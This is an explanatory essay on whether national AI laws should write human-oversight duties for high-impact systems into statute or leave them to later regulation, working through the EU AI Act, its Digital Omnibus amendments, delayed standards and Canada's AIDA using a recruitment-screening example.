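# Should national AI laws mandate human oversight of high-impact systems, or leave it to later regulation?

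## What does it mean for a law to require human oversight of AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. A legislature can require it by statute, or it can pass a broader law about AI risk and leave ministers, regulators or standards bodies to decide later whether people must oversee a system, and how. Legislatures have tried both approaches and several mixtures of the two.

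Suppose a company buys a tool from a software vendor to screen job applications, and rejects an applicant whom the tool ranked near the bottom. Someone at the company may have had a duty to look at the ranking before the rejection went out. The vendor may have had a duty to design the tool so that a recruiter could understand the ranking and reverse it. Or nobody may have had either duty, because the rules that would have created them did not exist yet. Which duties applied depends on what the legal text requires and on what kind of text it is.

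### The parties and the system

Under the European Union's AI Act, the vendor is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. The hiring company is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, and the applicant is an affected person. South Korea's AI Framework Act, in full effect since January 2026, instead places its duties on a single class of "AI business operators". Park (2026) explains in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that this left the science ministry to separate the roles in subordinate rules.

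Vendors often build their tools on another company's AI model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment system built this way on a general-purpose model. The system extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions and turns it into vectors, lists of numbers that capture what the text is about. It then scores each candidate by how closely the CV matches the job and ranks the candidates into a shortlist. HR staff make the final decision. Under the AI Act, the vendor is responsible for the finished tool, even though it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The deployer may then be unable to find out how the scoring works, and will struggle to oversee it.

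This matters only if the law classes the tool as high-impact, meaning that it imposes stricter duties because the tool can seriously affect people's safety, rights or opportunities. The EU's term is "high-risk", which Korean lawmakers also used before switching to "high-impact" while their bill was going through the National Assembly. Recruitment is on the EU's list, and involving a recruiter does not take a tool off it. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, includes a matching tool that gives recruiters scores and "top 5" lists. Recruiters are free to override these, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. It also classes a background-check tool as high-risk because the risk scores heavily influence who advances, even though human review is formally part of the process. Software that only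 organises CVs into a searchable database, or schedules interviews, does not face the stricter duties. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on classification state explicitly that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

### In the loop, on the loop, and after the decision

People in different disciplines use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements, from someone labelling training data to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a cleaner test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce a decision, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process still produces its result, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the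 person is on the loop and works as a switch.

At the hiring company, a recruiter is in the loop if no rejection goes out until the recruiter confirms it. The recruiter is on the loop if the tool sends rejections by itself every evening while the recruiter watches a dashboard and can pull an application back. In review after the decision, the recruiter might go through last month's rejections, notice that the tool marks people down for career breaks, and have the setting changed. That helps next month's applicants but not those already rejected, unless they can ask for their applications to be looked at again. Supervision is live if someone can act before the result takes effect. If the company holds all its rejection letters until a recruiter has reviewed the week's batch, Baum and Laux would treat that as live supervision with a delay.

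In the hiring system that Punzi and colleagues describe, HR staff make the final choice from a shortlist, so nobody gets a job without a human decision. But an applicant whom the tool ranked too low for the shortlist may be rejected without anyone having opened their file. A company could obey a rule that a person must make every decision to hire and still have nobody review that applicant, so the law's drafters have to specify which decision a person must be responsible for.

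A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything. A recruiter who has to click "approve" four hundred times in an afternoon may exercise no judgement, even though each decision requires that click. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for someone who is prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and step in, which is a demanding version of the on-the-loop role. They use the distinction to compare two EU provisions. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and its wording might allow a perfunctory human presence to avoid that restriction. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to be effective. Their usage is narrower than the ordinary legal one, which covers requirements for human approval as well as the power to intervene, and a legislature need not adopt it. Rubber-stamping remains a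 problem under either definition because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should raise doubt.

### Which text contains the rule

A duty to oversee the screening tool could be placed in any of four layers of law. The top layer is the statute, which the legislature passes and which binds everyone within its scope. The AI Act is formally a "regulation", but it is the EU's counterpart to a national statute because the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopted it. Statutes tend to take years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

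The next level is subordinate rules, the regulations and decrees that a government, minister or regulator makes under powers in the statute. They are as binding as the statute, but their makers can usually change them without passing a new act. Scassa (2023) explains in *Regulating AI in Canada* that a Canadian bill can split these powers between an individual minister and the Governor in Council, in effect the federal cabinet. Changes at this level can be substantial. Park argues that the Korean ministry used rulemaking to alter the underlying logic of the AI Framework Act, including whom it protects, without amending the statute.

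Specialist bodies write technical standards. For the AI Act, the Commission has asked two European standardisation organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, describes both organisations as private. Experts from industry, academia and wider society draft the standards, while Commission officials attend the meetings and comment. Vendors don't have to follow a standard, but if the Commission accepts it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden then falls on public authorities to prove otherwise. A legally cautious vendor will therefore treat such a harmonised standard as close to law.

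Guidance is an authority's explanation of how it interprets the rules. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a guideline of more than thirty pages on Article 14 alone. An authority can publish guidance quickly and revise it at any time. Guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores its own supervisor's published interpretation takes a risk.

In the EU, the standards have not moved faster than the statute, although one would expect the lower layers to. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extension to August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, they would skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry went well and hold any comments over for the next version. The first finished standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. By then,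 the one on human oversight had only reached the enquiry stage. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

Meanwhile the EU amended the AI Act itself in about eight months. The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. Among other changes, it postponed the duties covering recruitment tools to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready.

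### Five ways to draft the clause

A legislature can address the screening tool with roughly five kinds of clause. The model clauses here are illustrations and do not come from any actual statute.

| Drafting option | Model clause for the screening tool | Position on the day the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed duty in the statute | "The deployer shall appoint a trained person who has the information and authority to reverse any ranking before the deployer rejects an applicant." | The company must have that person in place. |
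| Named duty with delegated content | "The deployer shall ensure human oversight of the system in the manner that the Minister prescribes by regulation." | The company knows that oversight is coming, but not what it consists of. |
| General risk-management duty | "The provider and the deployer shall identify the risks that the system poses to applicants and take reasonable measures to reduce them." | The company must act on risk, but might choose a statistical test for bias over a human overseer. |
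| Enabling clause | "The Minister may make regulations requiring human oversight of systems that screen job applicants." | The company has no duty. |
| Right to human review | "An applicant whom the deployer rejects on the basis of the system's output may require a competent person to reconsider the application." | The applicant can ask for a second look, but nobody has to watch the system. |

Small changes of wording can matter as much as the choice of row. Suppose the named duty read "shall ensure human oversight, including any measures that the Minister prescribes". The company would have to do something from the start, and a court could ask whether it had done enough. If the duty instead read "shall ensure human oversight in the manner that the Minister prescribes", the company could argue that it had nothing to comply with until the regulations were made. The wording of the minister's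 power matters too, because "may make regulations" allows a minister to make none, whereas "shall make regulations within twelve months" at least puts a minister who misses the deadline in breach.

These options can be combined. A statute can impose a general duty to manage risk and add a power to require oversight later, which was broadly the design of Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. A right to review can be added to any of the other options. On its own, that right works only if the applicant knows that a tool was involved and takes the trouble to complain.

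Even the most detailed statute leaves some decisions to others. The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what an overseer must be able to do, but it requires only measures "commensurate with the risks" and lets the provider build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the article's basic standard as "relatively non-prescriptive". The article does not settle how quickly a recruiter must be able to react, what to do when an overseer has too much to watch, or whether anyone has to test for automation bias. The table of contents from DIN shows that the draft European standard has a heading for each of these. An enabling clause still fixes who may make the rules and on what subject, and a legislature can add a deadline or minimum content. Mandating oversight and leaving it to later regulation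 therefore differ in how much the statute settles.

### The case for each approach

The first argument for putting the duty in the statute is certainty. The vendor knows what to build, the hiring company knows whom to train, and the applicant's lawyer can point to a provision. The duty also takes effect when the statute does, without waiting for regulations that sometimes are never written. Scassa gives the example of Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, which was to let individuals sue offenders once the necessary regulations were in place. Twelve years later, the government still had not drafted them.

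Accountability is another reason to put the duty in a statute. Legislators debate a statute in public and vote on the record, and a later government needs their approval to weaken the duty. A minister can often loosen a regulation with much less attention. Standards bodies are even further removed from voters. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even a copy of the draft standard on human oversight costs at least €105.20 from DIN.

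Those who would leave the details for later reply that a legislature does not know enough to write them, and that any it writes will become outdated. Research on oversight is young, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are "yet to be understood", while it is already evident that oversight can fail easily. A statute that prescribes a method may lock in one that does not work, whereas a regulator or technical committee can correct such a mistake without waiting for parliamentary time.

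Different uses also call for different kinds of control. A company can hold back a rejection letter for a day while a recruiter reads the file. A car's automatic emergency brake, an example from Baum and Laux, acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, so people can control it only by setting its limits in advance. A statute that required human confirmation before every action would suit the hiring company but make the brake useless. Park argues more broadly that the harms AI causes vary from field to field and are hard to separate from the harms each field already regulates, so a uniform set of duties tends to overregulate and to duplicate existing law. The British government's 2023 white paper similarly proposed to regulate AI according to its likely outcomes in particular applications.

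Scassa accepts that AI law has to adapt but disputes that leaving its norms to later regulations makes it adaptable. In her account, adaptability comes from a regulator that can run supervised trials with companies, measure the effects of its rules and revise them. Without such a regulator, moving the norms out of the statute does not make the law more adaptable.

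## What does a detailed duty in the statute require?

The European Union's AI Act sets out its human-oversight duty in some detail and divides it between the two companies in the hiring example. Article 14 governs the tool the vendor builds, and Article 26 governs how the hiring company staffs and uses it. Neither applies to screening tools until 2 December 2027, so no company has had to comply yet and no court has ruled on a breach. Anyone interpreting the duty has to rely on its wording, the Commission's drafts and the unfinished standards.

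### What the vendor has to build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design includes the interface, so a vendor that sold a ranking engine without a screen where a recruiter could inspect and change the ranking would be in breach, even if the recruiter was conscientious.

Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a screening tool, the right most obviously at stake is protection from discrimination. The vendor has to consider both the tool's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter treating a rough score as a pass mark. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A vendor therefore could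 not excuse a badly tested model by saying that a recruiter oversees it.

The third paragraph makes the duty proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a tool that sends rejections by itself needs more oversight than one that only sorts a list of applicants. The provider chooses the measures before the sale. It can build a measure into the tool, such as blocking any rejection letter until a recruiter has opened the file, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly check on a sample of rejected applications.

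The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable the deployer's overseers to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, especially where the system makes recommendations on which people then decide
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
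- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The provider has to supply these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the paragraph does not oblige the overseer to use them. The provider may have complied in full even if a recruiter who could reverse any ranking never did. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still give in to it.

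The fifth paragraph, as the European Commission sets it out, applies only to remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Here the legislature did prescribe a method, and this is the only place where Article 14 requires a human decision before the system's result takes effect. The rule has a large exception, because EU or national law can lift it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the two-person check seems disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can do great damage.

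### What the hiring company has to do

The central duty on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, in the second paragraph, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who needs a manager's signature to overrule an AI system's ranking of applicants arguably lacks authority, and one who has to get through four hundred files in an afternoon arguably lacks support. The Commission's 2021 proposal placed weaker oversight duties on deployers, and *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the adopted text, describes the proposal as "thinner than the Regulation".

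The duty to train overseers stands out more now that the EU has relaxed the general duty on AI literacy. The Act originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, replaced that with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, and added that companies need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26(2) is stricter, because offering a course does not satisfy it if the person overseeing the tool is not competent.

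The hiring company must also follow the vendor's instructions for use, but it can decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the vendor has specified. If it controls the data that goes into the tool, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. It must also inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, so the applicant should learn that the company used the tool.

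Article 14 requires the vendor to give overseers the ability to stop the system, but Article 26(5) sometimes requires the deployer to stop using it. If the deployer has reason to think that the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. If a recruiter notices that the tool consistently ranks applicants with career breaks lower, and most of them are women, quietly correcting the rankings by hand would probably not be enough.

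Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), member states can add to these duties by keeping or introducing laws that better protect workers when employers use AI. It is less clear whether this covers applicants, who are not yet workers.

### Risk management and fines

The AI Act combines an explicit oversight duty with a general risk-management duty. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are and adopt measures against them. It must first try to remove or reduce a risk through design, then control what it cannot remove, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

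That process determines much of what Article 14 requires in practice. If the vendor finds that its tool misreads foreign qualifications, it should first try to fix the model. If errors remain, the vendor might flag every foreign degree for a recruiter to check. Under Article 9 alone, the vendor could argue that a statistical correction had reduced the risk enough that no recruiter needed to be able to intervene. Article 14 rules out that conclusion for any high-risk system, although the vendor still decides how much oversight is proportionate.

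Article 99 caps the fine for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook* gives that cap for each of the deployer's obligations under Article 26, and a vendor whose tool does not meet Article 14 faces the same cap. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, which is €300,000 for a firm with a turnover of €10 million. These are maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was.

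### Which tools escape the duty

A vendor has good reason to ask whether its tool is high-risk in the first place, because Article 14 does not apply if it isn't. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can qualify through any one of four routes:

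- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close the last route to a vendor that describes its ranking as preparation for the recruiter's decision. A task counts as preparatory if it supplies general input, such as pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions, but not if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. The vendor could not call ranking a narrow procedural task either, because the Commission excludes systems that score their material or label it "useful"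 or "less useful". Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register is narrow enough, since the answer is only "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

Adding a recruiter, even one with full power to overrule the tool, does not take the tool out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on what the tool is intended to do. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the tool's task fits one of the four routes to exemption. If adding an overseer were enough, a vendor could avoid the Act's oversight standards by promising oversight that doesn't meet them.

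Splitting the product up would not secure an exemption either. In the recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues describe, the step that extracts information from CVs might be exempt if the vendor sold it alone. But when it works together with the scoring and ranking, and the combination materially influences a decision about someone, the Commission treats the parts as a single system and the exemption does not apply.

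The exemption also has an absolute limit. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise fit one of the four routes. Profiling has the same meaning as in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by suitability therefore profiles them. The limit protects recruiters as well as applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to check whether its recruiters are departing from past hiring patterns. This could fit the third route, but the system is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

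For tools that do not profile anyone, the vendor decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database before putting it on the market, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus kept the registration duty but reduced the information the vendor must enter. The draft guidelines are also a little unclear about the test. In one paragraph, the Commission writes that there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, then adds that vendors must interpret those conditions in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. A vendor with a borderline tool could start from either sentence.

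### How effective is effective?

The statute requires a high-risk screening tool to have an override and a competent person to oversee it, but it does not specify how well that person must perform. If the recruiter with four hundred files has four hours to review them, that leaves 36 seconds for each. Neither article sets a minimum time per file, a maximum workload or a share of errors that the recruiter must catch.

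It is not even obvious what to measure. If the tool ranks 400 applicants and gets 20 of them wrong, one recruiter might overturn five rankings, all of them errors, and leave 15 mistakes. Another might overturn 60, correcting 15 errors but spoiling 45 rankings that were right, and leave 50 mistakes. The second recruiter is better if effectiveness means catching the tool's errors, but the first is better if it means getting the decisions right. The second recruiter might still better serve the aim in Article 14(2) if the errors they caught were the discriminatory ones.

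A court could eventually define "effectively", but only case by case and after harm has occurred. A vendor has to choose an interface and write its instructions before anyone sues. Legislators left the definition to technical standards and Commission guidelines, which were supposed to be ready first.

### The standards and guidelines that were meant to help

Some compliance plans still refer to the human-oversight standard by its old number, prEN 18229-1, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. That number comes from an earlier plan, described in a scope note from the Serbian standards institute, ISS, for Part 1 to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. The committee has since split Part 1. Its May 2026 draft covers only logging, and DIN lists human oversight as Part 3, prEN 18229-3.

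According to the contents list that DIN published with it, the draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It begins from risk scenarios, which follows the link between Articles 9 and 14, and has a heading for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Separate headings cover disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. On biometric identification, the draft covers the independence of the human reviewers, a sensible addition to the two-person rule, since a second reviewer who just follows the first adds little.

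If retrospective review alone can be enough for some systems, a vendor might meet the standard with a monthly audit of rejections. That depends largely on the conditions the final standard sets for each category.

The standard will also help the vendor more than the hiring company. DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance with the technical requirements for the system, including Article 14, but not with a deployer's duty under Article 26 to give its recruiters enough training, authority and support.

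The delay was visible well before the EU acted on it. In April 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) warned of delays in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), part of its series on the standards committee's work, though it still expected drafts to begin entering public consultation that summer. The separate draft on human oversight did not enter consultation until a year later. The draft on risk management was further along, but it was also slow. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), the committee finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* reports that CEN and CENELEC were aiming to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. Comments on the human-oversight draft were open until October, which left less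 than three months to deal with them and publish.

The Commission was also late in issuing its guidelines on classification, which Article 6 required by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The vendor can learn from these guidelines that its tool is high-risk, but not how to make oversight effective. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on the compliance duties will follow.

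### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. They now start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delays at 16 and 12 months and notes that the amendment withdrew nothing already in force.

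The Commission originally proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two dates above. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law replaced this with fixed delays. Companies now have a date they can plan around, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. They will also start on the fixed dates even if the standards are late again.

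The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by arguing that companies lacked the means to comply. They cite late standards and guidance, and the late creation of the national authorities that were to supervise the rules. In their view, keeping the original date would have raised costs more than was justified, and the missing support risked uneven application across member states. This argument has some merit. A vendor that redesigned its interface in 2026 might have had to redesign it again once the standard appeared, and a company with a question about its duties might have had no authority to ask.

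However, a company can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard. The missing standards are a fairly strong reason to delay the vendor's duties, because the vendor has to show that its whole system meets a set of technical requirements. They are a much weaker reason to delay the hiring company's duties, because nobody needs a European standard to choose a competent recruiter, train them and give them the authority to overrule a ranking. The legislators could have delayed Article 14 and let Article 26(2) start on time, at least for tools that already had an override. They also had a fallback in Article 41, which allows the Commission to write common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but those specifications were late as well.

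Besides postponing protection for 16 months, the delay enlarged the group of tools that may never have to comply. A system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption applies to the type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same design. A vendor that first sells a screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged version in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The effect will depend on how often vendors change their products and on what authorities count as a significant change, which might or might not include retraining the model on new CVs.

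Companies that prepared for August 2026 also did worse than those that waited, and both may remember that when the next deadline approaches. In the meantime, discrimination law and the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions still give the applicant some protection, but neither requires the company to appoint someone competent to oversee the tool.

The Omnibus also moved some decisions about oversight out of the statute. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of subordinate rule, to identify where sectoral product law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases it can limit how specific requirements apply, including Article 14. The change is larger for machinery. Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. So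 the EU now regulates hiring tools through a detailed duty in the statute, but industrial robots through rules that the Commission must write, with a deadline and a required level of protection.

### Brazil's version

Brazil's Senate passed a comparable bill, Bill 2338/2023, in December 2024. It gives human oversight of high-risk systems much the same aim as Article 14(2), to prevent or minimise risks to people's rights and freedoms. Unlike the AI Act, it also gives affected people the right to contest a decision and have a person review it, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where a special committee took it up in 2025. If the Chamber amends the bill, it must return to the Senate.

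### The screening tool under Articles 14 and 26

Suppose the vendor puts a new screening tool on the EU market in March 2028, too late to benefit from the rules for older systems. The tool profiles applicants, so the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply. The vendor then has to address each of the five abilities. The table gives one plausible design and, for each ability, a point the statute leaves open.

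| What the recruiter must be able to do | What the vendor might supply | What remains arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the tool | Test results for different jobs and groups of applicants, and an alert when the pattern of scores shifts | How much statistics a recruiter has to understand |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training, and a screen that asks for the recruiter's own view before showing the rank | Whether a written warning would have been enough |
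| Interpret the output | The main reasons for each score, such as a missing qualification | How closely those reasons must match the model's actual workings |
| Disregard, override or reverse it | A control that moves an applicant up the list | Whether the tool may demand a written justification for every change |
| Stop it | A switch that halts the ranking and holds unsent rejections | How quickly it must work |

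If the vendor built the tool on another company's model and cannot find out how that model represents a CV, the third row may require the vendor to use a simpler scoring method it can explain or press the model's maker for more information.

The hiring company then appoints, say, two recruiters, trains them on the tool and lets them overrule it without a manager's approval. It also has to give them enough time, which may be the most expensive part. It tells applicants that it uses the tool, keeps the logs and watches for problems. When a recruiter notices the pattern with career breaks, the company suspends the tool and reports the problem to the vendor and the authority.

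Both companies could do all of this without anyone having read the rejected applicant's CV. If the vendor judged a weekly sample of rejections proportionate, and the company checked its sample carefully, the applicant may still not have been in it. This satisfies Article 14 only if sampling counts as effective oversight for a tool with this much influence over people's careers. An applicant's lawyer would have a good argument that it does not, but no sentence in the statute settles the matter.

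## What happened when Canada and Ontario left oversight to later rules?

In June 2022, the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's private-sector privacy law. AIDA set out a framework and left most of the rules to regulations that the federal cabinet and a minister would write after the bill passed, but Parliament never passed it. Ontario's legislature passed an AI law in 2024 that covers only the public sector. It requires a person to oversee some AI systems, but the provincial cabinet has to decide which ones.

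### The bill of June 2022

AIDA's duties applied to anyone who designed, developed, supplied or operated an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The reference to trade tied the bill to the federal Parliament's powers, since the provinces regulate most employment. A vendor selling its screening tool across Canada would clearly have been covered. The hiring company might have argued that it was not covered because it was filling jobs in one province and not engaging in trade.

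*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the original duties alongside later changes. Under sections 7 to 9, a company had to assess whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the company had to take measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, then monitor whether it was following those measures and whether they worked. Harm meant physical or psychological harm, damage to property or economic loss to an individual. Biased output meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as sex. A tool that marked women down for career breaks would probably have produced biased output.

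None of these sections mentioned human oversight. They amounted to a general duty to manage risk, which the hiring company could perhaps have met by regularly testing for bias.

Even that duty did not yet apply to any system, because the bill defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in the regulations, and there were no regulations. The hiring company would not have had to put a recruiter in charge of the tool until the cabinet brought the Act into force, set criteria that covered recruitment and included human oversight among the required measures. The bill set no deadline for any of these decisions. It also left the cabinet to decide what could justify a biased output and what counted as the "material harm" that companies had to report.

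The bill did, however, set the maximum fines. A company that breached its duties faced up to C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, unless it could show due diligence. Members of Parliament were therefore voting on the penalty for breaking rules they had not seen. The exceptions were a few criminal offences at the end of the bill that did not depend on later rules, such as recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious physical harm and then did.

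### The companion document

The government explained its intentions in a separate paper, the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. Human oversight comes first in its list of principles for high-impact systems. Developers would have to build a system so that the people operating it could exercise "meaningful oversight", including by making its output interpretable enough for the context. The paper gives examples of measures for each stage of a system's life. A vendor might have to build in mechanisms for oversight, and a company using the tool might have to ensure adequate monitoring and intervene when needed.

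This is close to how the EU divides the work between Articles 14 and 26. But a company would not have broken the law by ignoring a principle in an explanatory paper, and a later cabinet could have written regulations that omitted oversight. The government also had examples it could have legislated for. The paper lists employment screening as a type of system of interest to the government, and mentions a multinational's CV-screening tool that discriminated against women.

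The paper also contains a two-year timetable. After the bill became law, the government would consult for six months, draft regulations for twelve, consult on the drafts for three and allow three more before the first ones took effect. Had Parliament passed the bill by the middle of 2023 and the government kept to its plan, Canadian rules on screening tools could have applied from the middle of 2025. That is well over two years before the EU's will apply, so leaving the details out of a statute can bring rules into force sooner.

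It depends on the government keeping to its plan, though, and the missing regulations under Canada's anti-spam law were not an encouraging precedent. The first regulations would not have led quickly to fines either, because the government intended to spend the initial years on education, guidelines and voluntary compliance. Administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a prosecution, needed separate regulations, and the government planned to create them only once the framework had matured.

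### Complaints from both directions

Elizabeth May, a Green Party MP, told the House of Commons in March 2023 that the bill's definition of "high-impact" was a tautology because it referred to regulations that did not exist. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked, according to openparliament.ca.

Scassa, the public-interest law clinic CIPPIC, and Christelle Tessono and colleagues criticised the bill for its missing substance and for the weak independence of the body that would enforce it. The two complaints are connected, because putting the rules in a statute lets courts and the public read what the law requires, which limits the damage a timid or conflicted enforcer can do. Under AIDA, the same government would have written the rules, decided when they took effect and enforced them.

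The bill did provide for an AI and Data Commissioner, but the minister could choose a senior official from his own department for the role and decide which powers to delegate. The law firm Blakes contrasted this with the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who is an independent agent of Parliament. The minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development, is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. In the companion document, the government argued that enforcement decisions in a new field are also policy decisions, so one minister should direct both in the early years. That is a reasonable description of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the person investigating a company should work for the minister responsible for promoting its industry.

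Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, argued from a business perspective that companies faced uncertainty about duties that had not yet been written, and that Canada should wait to see what its trading partners did. The government had a better answer to the second point than to the first. It wanted to define high-impact systems by regulation partly so that it could fit the definition to the EU's AI Act and other foreign rules as they took shape, which would have helped a Canadian vendor that exported its tool. In the meantime, neither the vendor nor its customers could tell whether to pay for an override screen and someone to use it.

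The government's broader defence was that the law had to be "agile" because AI was changing. It wanted to identify precisely which systems needed regulation, update the criteria as the technology advanced, and avoid burdening harmless systems. These aims support letting the cabinet change the list of high-impact systems, but not starting with an empty list, as the government more or less conceded the following year.

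### The amendments of November 2023

The Commons industry committee had been responsible for the bill since April 2023, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm bulletin. On 28 November, seventeen months after tabling AIDA, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee a rewritten version of AIDA's main duties. He wrote in the covering letter that companies and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity.

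The new text defined high-impact systems by their intended use and listed seven classes in a schedule at the end of the Act:

- employment, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide services to someone, at what price and in what order
- biometric identification without consent, and the assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
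- health care and emergency services, except medical devices that other law already regulates
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party to a case
- assistance to police officers in their law enforcement work

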